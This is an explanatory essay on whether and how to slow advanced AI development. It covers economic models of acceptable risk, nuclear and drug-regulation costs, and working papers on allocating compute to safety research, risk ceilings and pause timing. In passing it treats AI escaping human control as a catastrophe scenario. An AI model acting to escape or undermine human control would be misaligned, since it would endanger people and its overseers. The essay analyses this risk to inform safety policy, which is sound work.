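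Putting more weight on the distant future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if AI does not extend lives. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. Part of that increase comes from assuming an unchanged birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a stable population and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

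Jones prefers values of γ above 1, and finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility implies accepting almost any chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. On that view, the main reason to hurry is medicine, and cheaper goods and faster growth would not justify even a 10 percent risk of extinction.

His models leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's 2024 extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds that option. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had hidden some cases where a pause was the best choice.

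### When standing still is dangerous

Jones and Bostrom ask how much danger people should accept for the benefits of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that there may often be no such trade-off, because faster progress can also lower the total danger.

They start with state risk, which builds up over time. Suppose a society needs 20 years to develop defences that would make it safe, and faces a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe in each of those years. Its total risk is about 9.5 percent. If everything advances twice as fast, it spends only 10 years in danger and the risk falls to about 4.9 percent. If progress stops, the danger continues indefinitely and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. They point out that going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

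The argument for moving faster works only if society eventually becomes safer. To show why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they spend more on protection. In their model, the danger rises while society is poor and inventive, then falls once it is rich enough to give up more consumption for safety. Growth makes that decline start sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contrasts an early version of this model with a 2016 model by Jones, in which growth does no harm in itself but draws inventors away from work on safety.

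Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result applies when everything that affects the danger speeds up together. In their counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. AI development could easily follow this pattern if companies double the speed of capability research without speeding up safety research.

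Step risk also weakens the argument, because making dangerous inventions sooner doesn't change that risk, but never making them would avoid it. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and may be high, and that faster growth lowers the total danger only up to that rate.

Richer societies may also fail to buy the protection they would want. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe scenarios, from extinction to abundance, for AI that can do all economically valuable work. In one, people lock in the AI's values before they realise that rising consumption makes extinction more likely. The AI keeps delivering prosperity, but too little of it goes to safety.

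In their numerical version, Growiec and Prettner cautiously assume that the danger grows slowly. The yearly chance of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount. If each doubling took seven years and added 0.01 percentage points, the yearly risk would be only 0.1 percent after 70 years, but the cumulative risk would be about 3.5 percent and would keep growing. They add that humanity could also lose control gradually, without dying out. They conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in AI safety.

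### Learning before adoption or through it

Delay can also give society time to find out how dangerous a technology is. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may cause disaster, and industries that have adopted it may not be able to go back. The longer society goes without bad news, the more confident it can be that the technology is safe. The best plan in the model is therefore to adopt it slowly at first, in a few industries, and then faster.

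If the damage would grow in proportion to the productivity gains, societies should adopt a more powerful technology more slowly, contrary to the usual commercial logic that a better product should reach the market sooner. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too fast because they do not bear all of the damage.

In this model, society learns as time passes, even if few people use the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people may discover the harms only by using the technology. They would then learn little by waiting, and faster adoption would reveal the problems sooner. His case is stronger when people can reverse the adoption after something goes wrong.

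Gans's argument works well for ordinary failures. An AI model that gives bad advice once in 100,000 cases may pass every laboratory test, but its developer can find and correct the fault once millions of people use it. Anthropic has likewise warned investors that dangerous abilities may appear only after release. But nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a company cannot recall a model after someone has stolen its weights. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that some harm is irreversible fits those dangers better. Bostrom's late pause is a possible compromise because it lets researchers study the finished system before the public depends on it.

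### What happens during the extra years

Accelerationists can point out that ordinary deaths are certain, while an AI catastrophe is speculative. During each year of delay, 62 million people die whom a successful technology might have saved. Delay also prolongs other dangers that better AI might help control. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper to explain why going faster may be safer.

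They also doubt that real pauses would resemble the ones in the models. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is less worried about a leading company that spends part of its lead on safety, as Anthropic says it is doing, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up.

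Advocates of delay reply that a cure that arrives ten years late still helps everyone alive by then and everyone born afterwards, whereas extinction would permanently end such benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, people who die during the delay lose very little, since an early launch would have killed them too. This argument applies even if future generations are left out. In Bostrom's table, which counts only the living, the best choice is to wait about 14 years when the initial risk is 80 percent and safety research makes moderate progress.

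The two sides disagree about the size of the risk and about whose lives count, but those differences alone do not settle whether to wait. Take two people who both put the initial risk at 50 percent and both use Bostrom's simplest timing model:

| Share of remaining risk that safety research removes each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
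| 90% | 1.7 years |

Someone who expects almost no progress on safety should launch the technology at once, because waiting would only add deaths, while someone who expects progress of 10 percent a year should wait for most of a decade. The rate of progress also matters to people who care mainly about the long-term future. They will give up far more for safety, but they also have no reason to prolong a dangerous period in which nobody is making the next step safer.

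Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching advanced AI against the other dangers that build up while humanity waits, and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent can be rational. Selfish people who want to survive should accept a larger risk, so better safety techniques could tempt them to launch sooner, which would offset some of the techniques' benefit.

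The progress rate that divides the two sides depends partly on how many researchers and chips go into safety during the delay. In Bostrom's model, a pause without safety progress only shortens the expected lives of people now alive, unless the risk is above 97 percent.

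## What strict safety rules have cost in nuclear power and medicine

Models of delaying AI rely largely on assumed numbers, but decades of data exist on nuclear power and medicine. Governments have tightened safety rules in both fields since the 1960s, and economists have estimated what people gave up as a result, including cheaper electricity, cleaner air and new medicines.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

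American nuclear reactors became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience, whereas manufacturers usually cut costs with practice. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even when companies kept building the same design, and for three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

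A safety rule can raise costs by requiring a thicker wall or a spare pump. A rule that changes during construction can cost far more, because engineers have to redraw their plans, crews may have to tear out finished work, and the owner keeps paying interest on a plant that isn't earning anything yet. Interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of nuclear plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun a decade later. With interest, $1 billion of construction therefore cost about $1.5 billion for the earlier plants and $2.9 billion for the later ones. Delays and high interest rates both contributed to the increase.

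Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one standard plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72 percent of the increase. The government database behind these figures lists the causes as new safety rules, constant redesign, rework, low morale and managers preoccupied with inspections. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed, so the 72 percent is not the share caused by safety rules.

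To estimate that share more closely, they studied the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its direct costs more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the rise to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. Design changes caused another 30 percent, and the remaining 40 percent or so came from a fall in productivity that rules did not directly cause. In one survey of workers at six plants, missing tools and materials accounted for 27 percent of their unproductive time.

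Safety probably accounts for more than 30 percent of the increase, because some of the design changes also had a safety purpose. For example, a newer reactor that can cool itself without an operator needed a steel shell five times as thick. But the direct costs of the containment building were only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so the estimate is weak evidence about the plant as a whole.

Experience abroad suggests that nuclear power does not have to become more expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that costs rose much less in many places than in the United States, and fell in some. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, written by one of the three, the worst American increases came after the 1979 accident at Three Mile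 Island, which happened when about a third of the American fleet was under construction. Long delays followed.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that these figures leave out interest and that the study chose its data selectively. The first objection is serious because interest makes up much of the cost of delay. Independent figures are also scarce for some of the countries with the best reported cost records, including South Korea. Still, the countries with milder cost increases had safety rules too, which suggests that changing the rules during construction raised costs more than strictness itself did.

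### What replaced the closed reactors

Construction costs fall first on the builder, but the cost to the public also depends on what generates electricity in place of nuclear plants. Economists could study this after March 2011, when a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.

Germany immediately shut almost half of its reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to estimate the effect of the closures. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly because air pollution from fossil fuels killed more people.

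Their 2019 working paper gave a higher figure, $12 billion a year, with deaths making up more than 70 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies a value of about $7.6 million per death. The published range is lower, so the estimate of 1,100 deaths may also be too high. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reports that the closures also raised electricity prices, which increased most producers' profits at their customers' expense.

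Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that the closures were worthwhile only if one greatly overestimates the risk or cost of a nuclear accident. A rough calculation supports them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have a 1 in 750 chance of such an accident each year. To justify a cost of €3 billion a year, the average accident would have to cost

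€3 billion × 750 = €2.25 trillion

which is most of Germany's annual GDP at the time. Two accidents are too few for a precise rate, but the odds would have to be several times worse to change the conclusion.

A stronger objection is that nobody knows what Germany would have built if the reactors had stayed open. If the closures sped up investment in wind and solar power, the long-run cost is smaller than the estimate based on hourly data from existing power plants. The estimate also values every death equally, although air pollution mostly kills older people, who lose fewer years of life.

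When all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped, utilities burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) treated the price rise as a natural experiment because its cause was unrelated to people's health. They found that people used less electricity and more died in very cold weather.

They compared these deaths with the accident's toll in a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The evacuation killed an estimated 1,232 people, and radiation is projected to eventually kill 130. If the estimates hold for the whole country, higher electricity prices probably killed over 340 people a year, exceeding the combined toll of 1,362 within four years.

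This comparison doesn't show whether closing the reactors was a mistake. The accident had already happened, so the closures could only help by preventing future ones. About 90 percent of the accident's death toll came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. In the abstract of their revised paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), Neidell and his co-authors kept the finding about cold weather but dropped the comparison. The government might also have prevented some of the deaths from cold by subsidising winter heating, without restarting a reactor.

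### The two errors in approving a drug

A drug regulator can approve a drug that is harmful or useless (a Type I error), or delay or reject one that works (a Type II error). When a bad drug reaches patients, journalists can identify the victims and the official who approved it. When patients die waiting for a good drug, nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. Officials therefore have a personal reason to prefer delay, even when more people die as a result.

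The main American drug rules followed a disaster in Europe, where the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in the early 1960s. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market under existing law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. Public alarm helped Congress pass stricter rules in 1962. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The new law also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical testing.

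Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of drugs with a new active ingredient fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. He used earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors to build a model of drug introductions. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the 1962 drug law, so he attributed the whole decline to the law. The number of new drugs also fell by 54 percent relative to Britain's, so a worldwide slowdown is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

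Peltzman found that new drugs from before 1962 mostly kept their customers. He reasoned that doctors and patients would abandon a useless drug within about four years, so this suggested that the fall in new drugs had deprived patients of useful ones. He estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and another $50 million from weaker price competition, while saving less than $75 million by avoiding ineffective drugs. He compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases.

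The evidence from the American Medical Association's drug evaluations is more mixed. By Peltzman's deliberately broad count, 20 percent of the evaluated drugs from 1960–62 were of doubtful value or had a cheaper alternative, compared with about 10 percent of those from 1964–70. The rules may have screened out some bad drugs, though the difference could be chance. If these shares held for all new drugs, the law kept out nearly three useful drugs for every doubtful one.

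Policymakers gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to work out whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily, according to an essay on the Cato Institute's website. The magazine Reason, which admired Peltzman's study, expected the FDA's defenders to deny that consumers can judge whether a drug works. That objection would have some merit, because many patients recover without treatment, so a useless drug can keep its reputation for years. Peltzman's paper also left drug safety to a longer study, and he warned that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs.

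Some delay comes from having too few reviewers, and money to hire more can reduce it without weakening the standard of evidence. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that allow the FDA to hire more staff and work to deadlines, and Congress later extended the system to generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. After Congress renewed the generic programme in 2017 and the FDA reduced barriers to entry, more companies entered the market and prices fell. Cheap copies weaken the incentive to invent new drugs, but the benefits of competition appear to have outweighed that loss. This evidence is less relevant to reviewing new drugs faster, because a generic has the same active ingredient as a drug that patients have already used for years.

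### How strict the evidence should be

In a typical trial, the FDA accepts a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* that the best threshold is 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but only 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

The working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explains the method. They assume that half of all tested drugs work, and choose the threshold and the size of the trial that minimise

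expected harm = ½N(c₁α + c₂β) + harm during the trial

where N is the number of people with the disease, α is the chance of approving a useless drug with side effects, and β is the chance of rejecting an effective one. The harm per patient from each error is c₁ or c₂, on a scale where 1 is death. They set c₁ at 0.07 for every disease and use the severity of the disease for c₂. A larger trial reduces both errors, but it exposes more people to a possibly useless drug and makes everyone else wait longer for a good one.

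| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

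People with a fatal disease and no treatment have more to gain from an uncertain drug, so regulators should generally accept weaker evidence for drugs that might help them.

The exact thresholds are much less reliable. The method sets c₂ to the full severity of the disease, as if rejecting an effective drug meant losing a cure, although the trial is designed to detect only a small benefit. If an effective drug for pancreatic cancer instead removes a tenth of the disease's harm, the best threshold for a trial of the same size falls from 27.9 percent to about 8 percent. If it is also true that only one tested drug in ten works, the threshold falls to about 1.4 percent, which is stricter than the FDA's usual standard.

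These starting odds therefore need evidence of their own. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the FDA's approach of basing them on information available before a trial rather than describing them as personal belief.

### Where the comparison with catastrophe breaks down

In both fields, the harm done by caution depended on the available alternatives. Closing a reactor caused deaths when coal replaced it, and would have caused far fewer if wind had. Rejecting a drug does more harm when patients have no other treatment. The same should hold for AI. People would lose more from delaying a model that could find new medicines than from delaying one that writes advertisements slightly better than existing models do.

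The record of nuclear power and medicine is a poorer guide to how much caution is justified when the danger is extinction. A reactor accident can kill many people and make a region uninhabitable, but engineers and regulators survive to study it. After Three Mile Island, for example, the American nuclear regulator tightened its quality rules. A company can withdraw a harmful drug, and the formula above limits the damage from approving one to people who have the disease. An AI system that escaped human control might also kill people who had never used it.

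Economists can also compare patients who took a drug with those who did not, or estimate the rate of severe nuclear accidents from thousands of reactor-years. No such record can exist for human extinction, because people can study the past only if humanity has survived so far.

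## Which use of computing power should pay for safety research

There are no earlier catastrophes to study, so anyone who wants to limit the danger from AI has to rely on models and judgment. The most concrete proposals are for how a company should divide its compute. When all of a company's chips are busy, extra compute for safety research has to come from serving customers or from capability research, and the effect on the danger depends on which is cut.

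In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four ways in which the American government could slow the most advanced AI:

1. A temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve outside customers and none for training or research.
2. Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the company publishes.
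3. An age limit on the models that help with AI research. Companies could use only those that finished training at least nine months earlier, for example.
4. A cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

The group would start with the pause because it needs the least preparation, then move to either the minimum shares or the age limit. It considers the risk cap the best option if governments can run it well. A company could meet the cap by choosing a safer method that needs ten times as much compute, a choice the other rules would not reward. But companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. The example cap is also very loose compared with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure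 per flight hour.

Of these options, only the minimum shares guarantee compute for safety research. A pause sends every chip to customers, the age limit slows research without reallocating any chips, and the risk cap lets each company decide. A company might start with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Minimums of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research would cut its capability research to 5 percent.

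In a working paper of November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether taking computing power for safety research from capability research would sacrifice less than taking it from other uses. In a companion paper, he asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how well safety research works. He is the only author of both, and neither appears to have been peer reviewed. He says that Anthropic's Claude helped derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the drafts, and that he checked its output.

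### How compute drives capability

The model follows one company from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering to the point at which it outperforms the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Its speed is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

where t is time in months, K is the company's total compute and x is the share of it in capability research. The exponent ε sets how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it at ½, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed. The term φ(F) reflects the help that AI gives to AI research, and it rises tenfold over the period. Total compute doubles every six months. With half of it in capability research, the company finishes in 18 months.

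If the company halves that share to 25 percent, research at any given capability and date runs at 1/√2, or 71 percent, of its former speed. If compute never grew, the work would take √2 times as long, so the company would finish after 25.5 months, a delay of 7.5 months.

The delay is shorter because compute does grow. With ε at ½, research capacity doubles every 12 months, and the total research a company can do by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed this reaches 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83, by the time the company finishes. The slower company must continue until the same expression reaches 1.83 × √2, or about 2.59:

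2^(t/12) = 3.59, so t ≈ 22.1 months

The delay is therefore 4.1 months. The slower company works on the later stages when it has more chips, which makes up part of the lost time.

The same formula gives a rough test of the minimum shares. With only 5 percent of compute in capability research, the company would finish about 15 months late. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so that delay could use up the whole lead. The group assumes that published safety work would also advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would, in which case the delay would be about 10 months.

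### How safety research reduces the danger

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s)

Here s is the share of compute in safety research, σ is the knowledge gained each month at the usual share of 5 percent, and y(s) shows how much faster or slower learning becomes at other shares. Gan uses σ = 0.086 and

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s ÷ 0.05)

Half of a company's usual safety learning comes from studying the models its customers use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half does need dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 20 percent makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, and raising it from 5 to 100 percent makes learning about 2.7 times as fast.

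Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard, which is the rate per month at which catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. In this model, catastrophe means that people irreversibly lose control of AI. The hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

where h(F) is the state risk per month of having a model of capability F, and k(F) is the step risk for each unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the speed dF/dt turns step risk into a monthly rate. The factor e^(−S) is the protection that knowledge gives. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard, and a month of research at the usual share lowers all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

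As before, adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). This is lower than H because a catastrophe can happen only once. If three companies each carried a 1 percent hazard per month for 18 months, H would be 3 × 0.01 × 18 = 0.54, and the probability would be 42 percent. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, H would be 0.9 and the probability 59 percent. A monthly cap therefore gives little protection unless it keeps the hazard well below the limit in most months or the dangerous period is short.

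In the main scenario, the monthly hazard at full speed rises from 0.005 at the start to 1.2 at the end, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The total risk of 75 percent is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, whose staff developed their proposal in less than a week. All the risk levels that follow depend on this figure.

### Taking the compute from customers

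Gan compares the two sources by what customers lose. They lose directly when a company serves them with fewer chips, and indirectly when it slows capability research, because better models reach them later. In the main comparison, a regulator may impose a total loss equal to 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received over the 18 months.

If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, their share of compute can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent, raising safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent. Customers lose 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value, under the model's assumption that value grows with the square root of compute. Capability research stays at 50 percent, so every new AI model arrives on schedule.

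Knowledge then grows 36 percent faster. By month 18, this makes the final model about 43 percent less dangerous than it would have been. The cumulative hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.86, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

The company can get more protection for the same loss to customers by using more of its computing power for safety research early. Knowledge gained in the first month protects against the danger in every later month. Customers also lose less service from an early cut, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then.

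| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, one change of shares | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Customers pay, up to eleven changes | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

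A simple rule achieves most of this benefit. In the third row, the company puts about a quarter of its compute into safety for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual shares. The more complicated rule lowers the risk by only one more percentage point. Since the hazard functions are guesses, the extra precision has little practical value.

Devoting computing power to safety research early also helps if the danger is much smaller. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the best rule that takes this computing power from customer services lowers the risk to 13.8 percent. If the risk is 5 percent, the best such rule lowers it to 2.6 percent. A regulator would have reason to delay safety research relative to customer services only if the research became much more productive as models improved. Under the main assumptions, its productivity would have to more than triple over the period.

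### When capability research should pay

Taking a percentage point of compute for safety research from capability research instead of from customers delays completion by about three days (0.11 months). The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. On the main assumptions, the extra learning matters more than the extra exposure, and a point taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers. The exposure would outweigh the learning if safety research were less than about a sixth as effective as assumed.

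The delay also has a cost that is easy to overlook. Once AI has reached the end of the scale, the company no longer needs capability research and can give the freed chips to customers. In the most favourable case, the customers' share jumps to 95 percent of compute, and every day of delay postpones that gain. In the least favourable case, customers cannot use the freed chips, perhaps because the company built them for training, and their share stays at 45 percent. Gan calculates the effects of moving one more percentage point into safety, starting from the 14.8 percent rule:

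| Source of the compute | Hazard removed | Services lost, in index units | Hazard removed per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for safety research from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capability research if customers can use the freed chips, and more if they cannot. The losses are equal when customers end up with 63.5 percent of all compute after completion.

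The choice also depends on how much of its compute the company initially uses for capability research. If that share is above about 64 percent, the compute for safety research should come from capability research, even if customers could use every freed chip. (The similarity to 63.5 percent is a coincidence.) Taking one percentage point of compute from capability research is a smaller proportional cut when the share is larger, so it causes less delay. If the share is below 42 percent, the compute should come from what customers use, even if they could not use the freed chips.

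| Assumption | Main value | Customers should pay in both cases | Research should pay in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute in capability research | 50% | Below 42% | Above 64% |
| ε, the response of research speed to compute | 0.5 | Above 0.85 | Below 0.31 |
| Power of services that gives their value | 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 0.25 |

Gan concludes that Anthropic should now take the computing power for safety research from its other research, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers. But that figure includes free users and safety research. Without them, the share is about 62 percent, just below the threshold, but this is a rough estimate. A company's spending can also shift quickly. OpenAI's estimated research share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to half in 2025, which would have moved it from above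 the threshold to the middle range.

The value of services is even harder to estimate. The last row of the table covers how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers, and a lower power means a faster fall. Short-run estimates of how demand for AI responds to price suggest a faster fall than the main assumption, which favours cutting research. But customers may find new uses for cheap AI over several years, and these estimates would miss them.

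A larger sacrifice also shifts more of the burden to capability research. Customers give up their least valuable uses first, so each further chip taken from them hurts them more than the last. Once the regulator is willing to impose a loss of more than about 30 percent of services, taking the next chip from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the freed compute.

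For small sacrifices, when compute is moved to safety research matters more than which use it comes from. In the main scenario, moving it earlier lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points, and also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by at most another 0.9 points. The source matters much more at a company devoted mainly to research. If capability research uses 65 percent of compute and customers cannot use the freed chips, allowing cuts to that research lowers the risk by 8.5 points.

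A company might not take compute for safety research from the use where society would lose least. Anthropic reports more customer demand than it can serve, yet uses most of its compute for other things. Gan infers that it values another chip in research more than the revenue that chip would earn. If so, a company would prefer to take the compute from customers, even when Gan's calculation shows that society would lose less if it came from research. His model measures what customers lose, not what the company prefers, so a company's lost lead matters in the model only if the delay exceeds 12 months.

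### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

These rules set shares of compute but don't limit the resulting risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator who wants to guarantee that the hazard never exceeds a fixed monthly ceiling and that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. The deadline is meant to stop a rival from taking the lead.

The example ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must therefore build enough knowledge to satisfy

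e^S ≥ 57, so S ≥ 4.05

With every chip in safety research, S grows by at most 0.236 a month at the assumed productivity, so reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which leaves 30 months in all. If safety research is only a times as productive as assumed, the company needs

17.2 ÷ a ≤ 30, so a ≥ 0.57

If productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level, no rule makes it possible to keep both promises. The real minimum is higher, because the 57 percent figure assumes that all the compute goes to safety for 30 months, leaving none to develop the model.

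Gan therefore also describes a plan that works, in which the company spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The rest goes to safety. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. The paper does not establish whether any plan would work between 57 and 69 percent.

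This guarantee is a heavy burden on customers, who receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. The loss looks small over five years because the total includes the much larger services that follow completion. Few AI companies could survive two and a half years without selling anything.

Better evidence about how productive safety research is could reduce the services that customers lose. A regulator who was sure the research was as productive as assumed could require only 7.5 months of safety work at the start. The company would then put 21 percent of its compute into capability research, 40 percent into safety and 39 percent into serving customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, but they would still lose about half in the first two years.

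No such evidence exists, and Gan chose the assumed productivity to match an illustrative example. A regulator who cannot rule out much weaker results has to choose which promise to give up. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, and the danger at full speed is still 75 percent, enforcing the ceiling requires a 25-month delay. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, it requires 52 months.

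Keeping the monthly hazard under a ceiling would not by itself make development safe. A hazard just below 0.049 in each of 30 months would add up to a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly higher than the risk at full speed. The plans above carry less risk because their hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

Fixed shares of compute, by contrast, determine when each level of capability will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that delayed completion by a year would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live longer with each dangerous model. An age limit on research models that caused the same delay would raise the risk by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come late, when the models are most dangerous.

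A regulator can still choose a sensible division of compute without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan tested ten versions of how safety research might work, excluding cases where it also speeds up capability. The same division came within 0.3 percentage points of the best constant division in every version. But even the best choice may reduce the risk only slightly. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed and the models themselves are unchanged, the risk is 97.9 percent at full speed and 96.8 percent under the chosen rule.

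### Pausing early or late

The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development late. It expects a month with a more capable model to be more useful to safety researchers, and it criticises fixed compute shares because most of the extra time they provide comes when models are less capable. Bostrom argues similarly for studying a finished system before launching it. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, however, the best time to pause is at the start.

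The disagreement comes from two assumptions. In the main scenario, safety research is equally productive throughout, and lessons from an early model protect just as well against later ones. A 12-month pause at the start, with the idle research compute moved to safety, then cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause of the same kind does better.

Gan also tests assumptions that favour waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best pause begins in the tenth month and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. Neither change alone makes waiting much better. In this model, then, pausing early adds little risk even under assumptions that favour waiting. Waiting until the last two months is too late, because by then the existing AI model is so dangerous that keeping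 it in use adds more risk than the learning removes.

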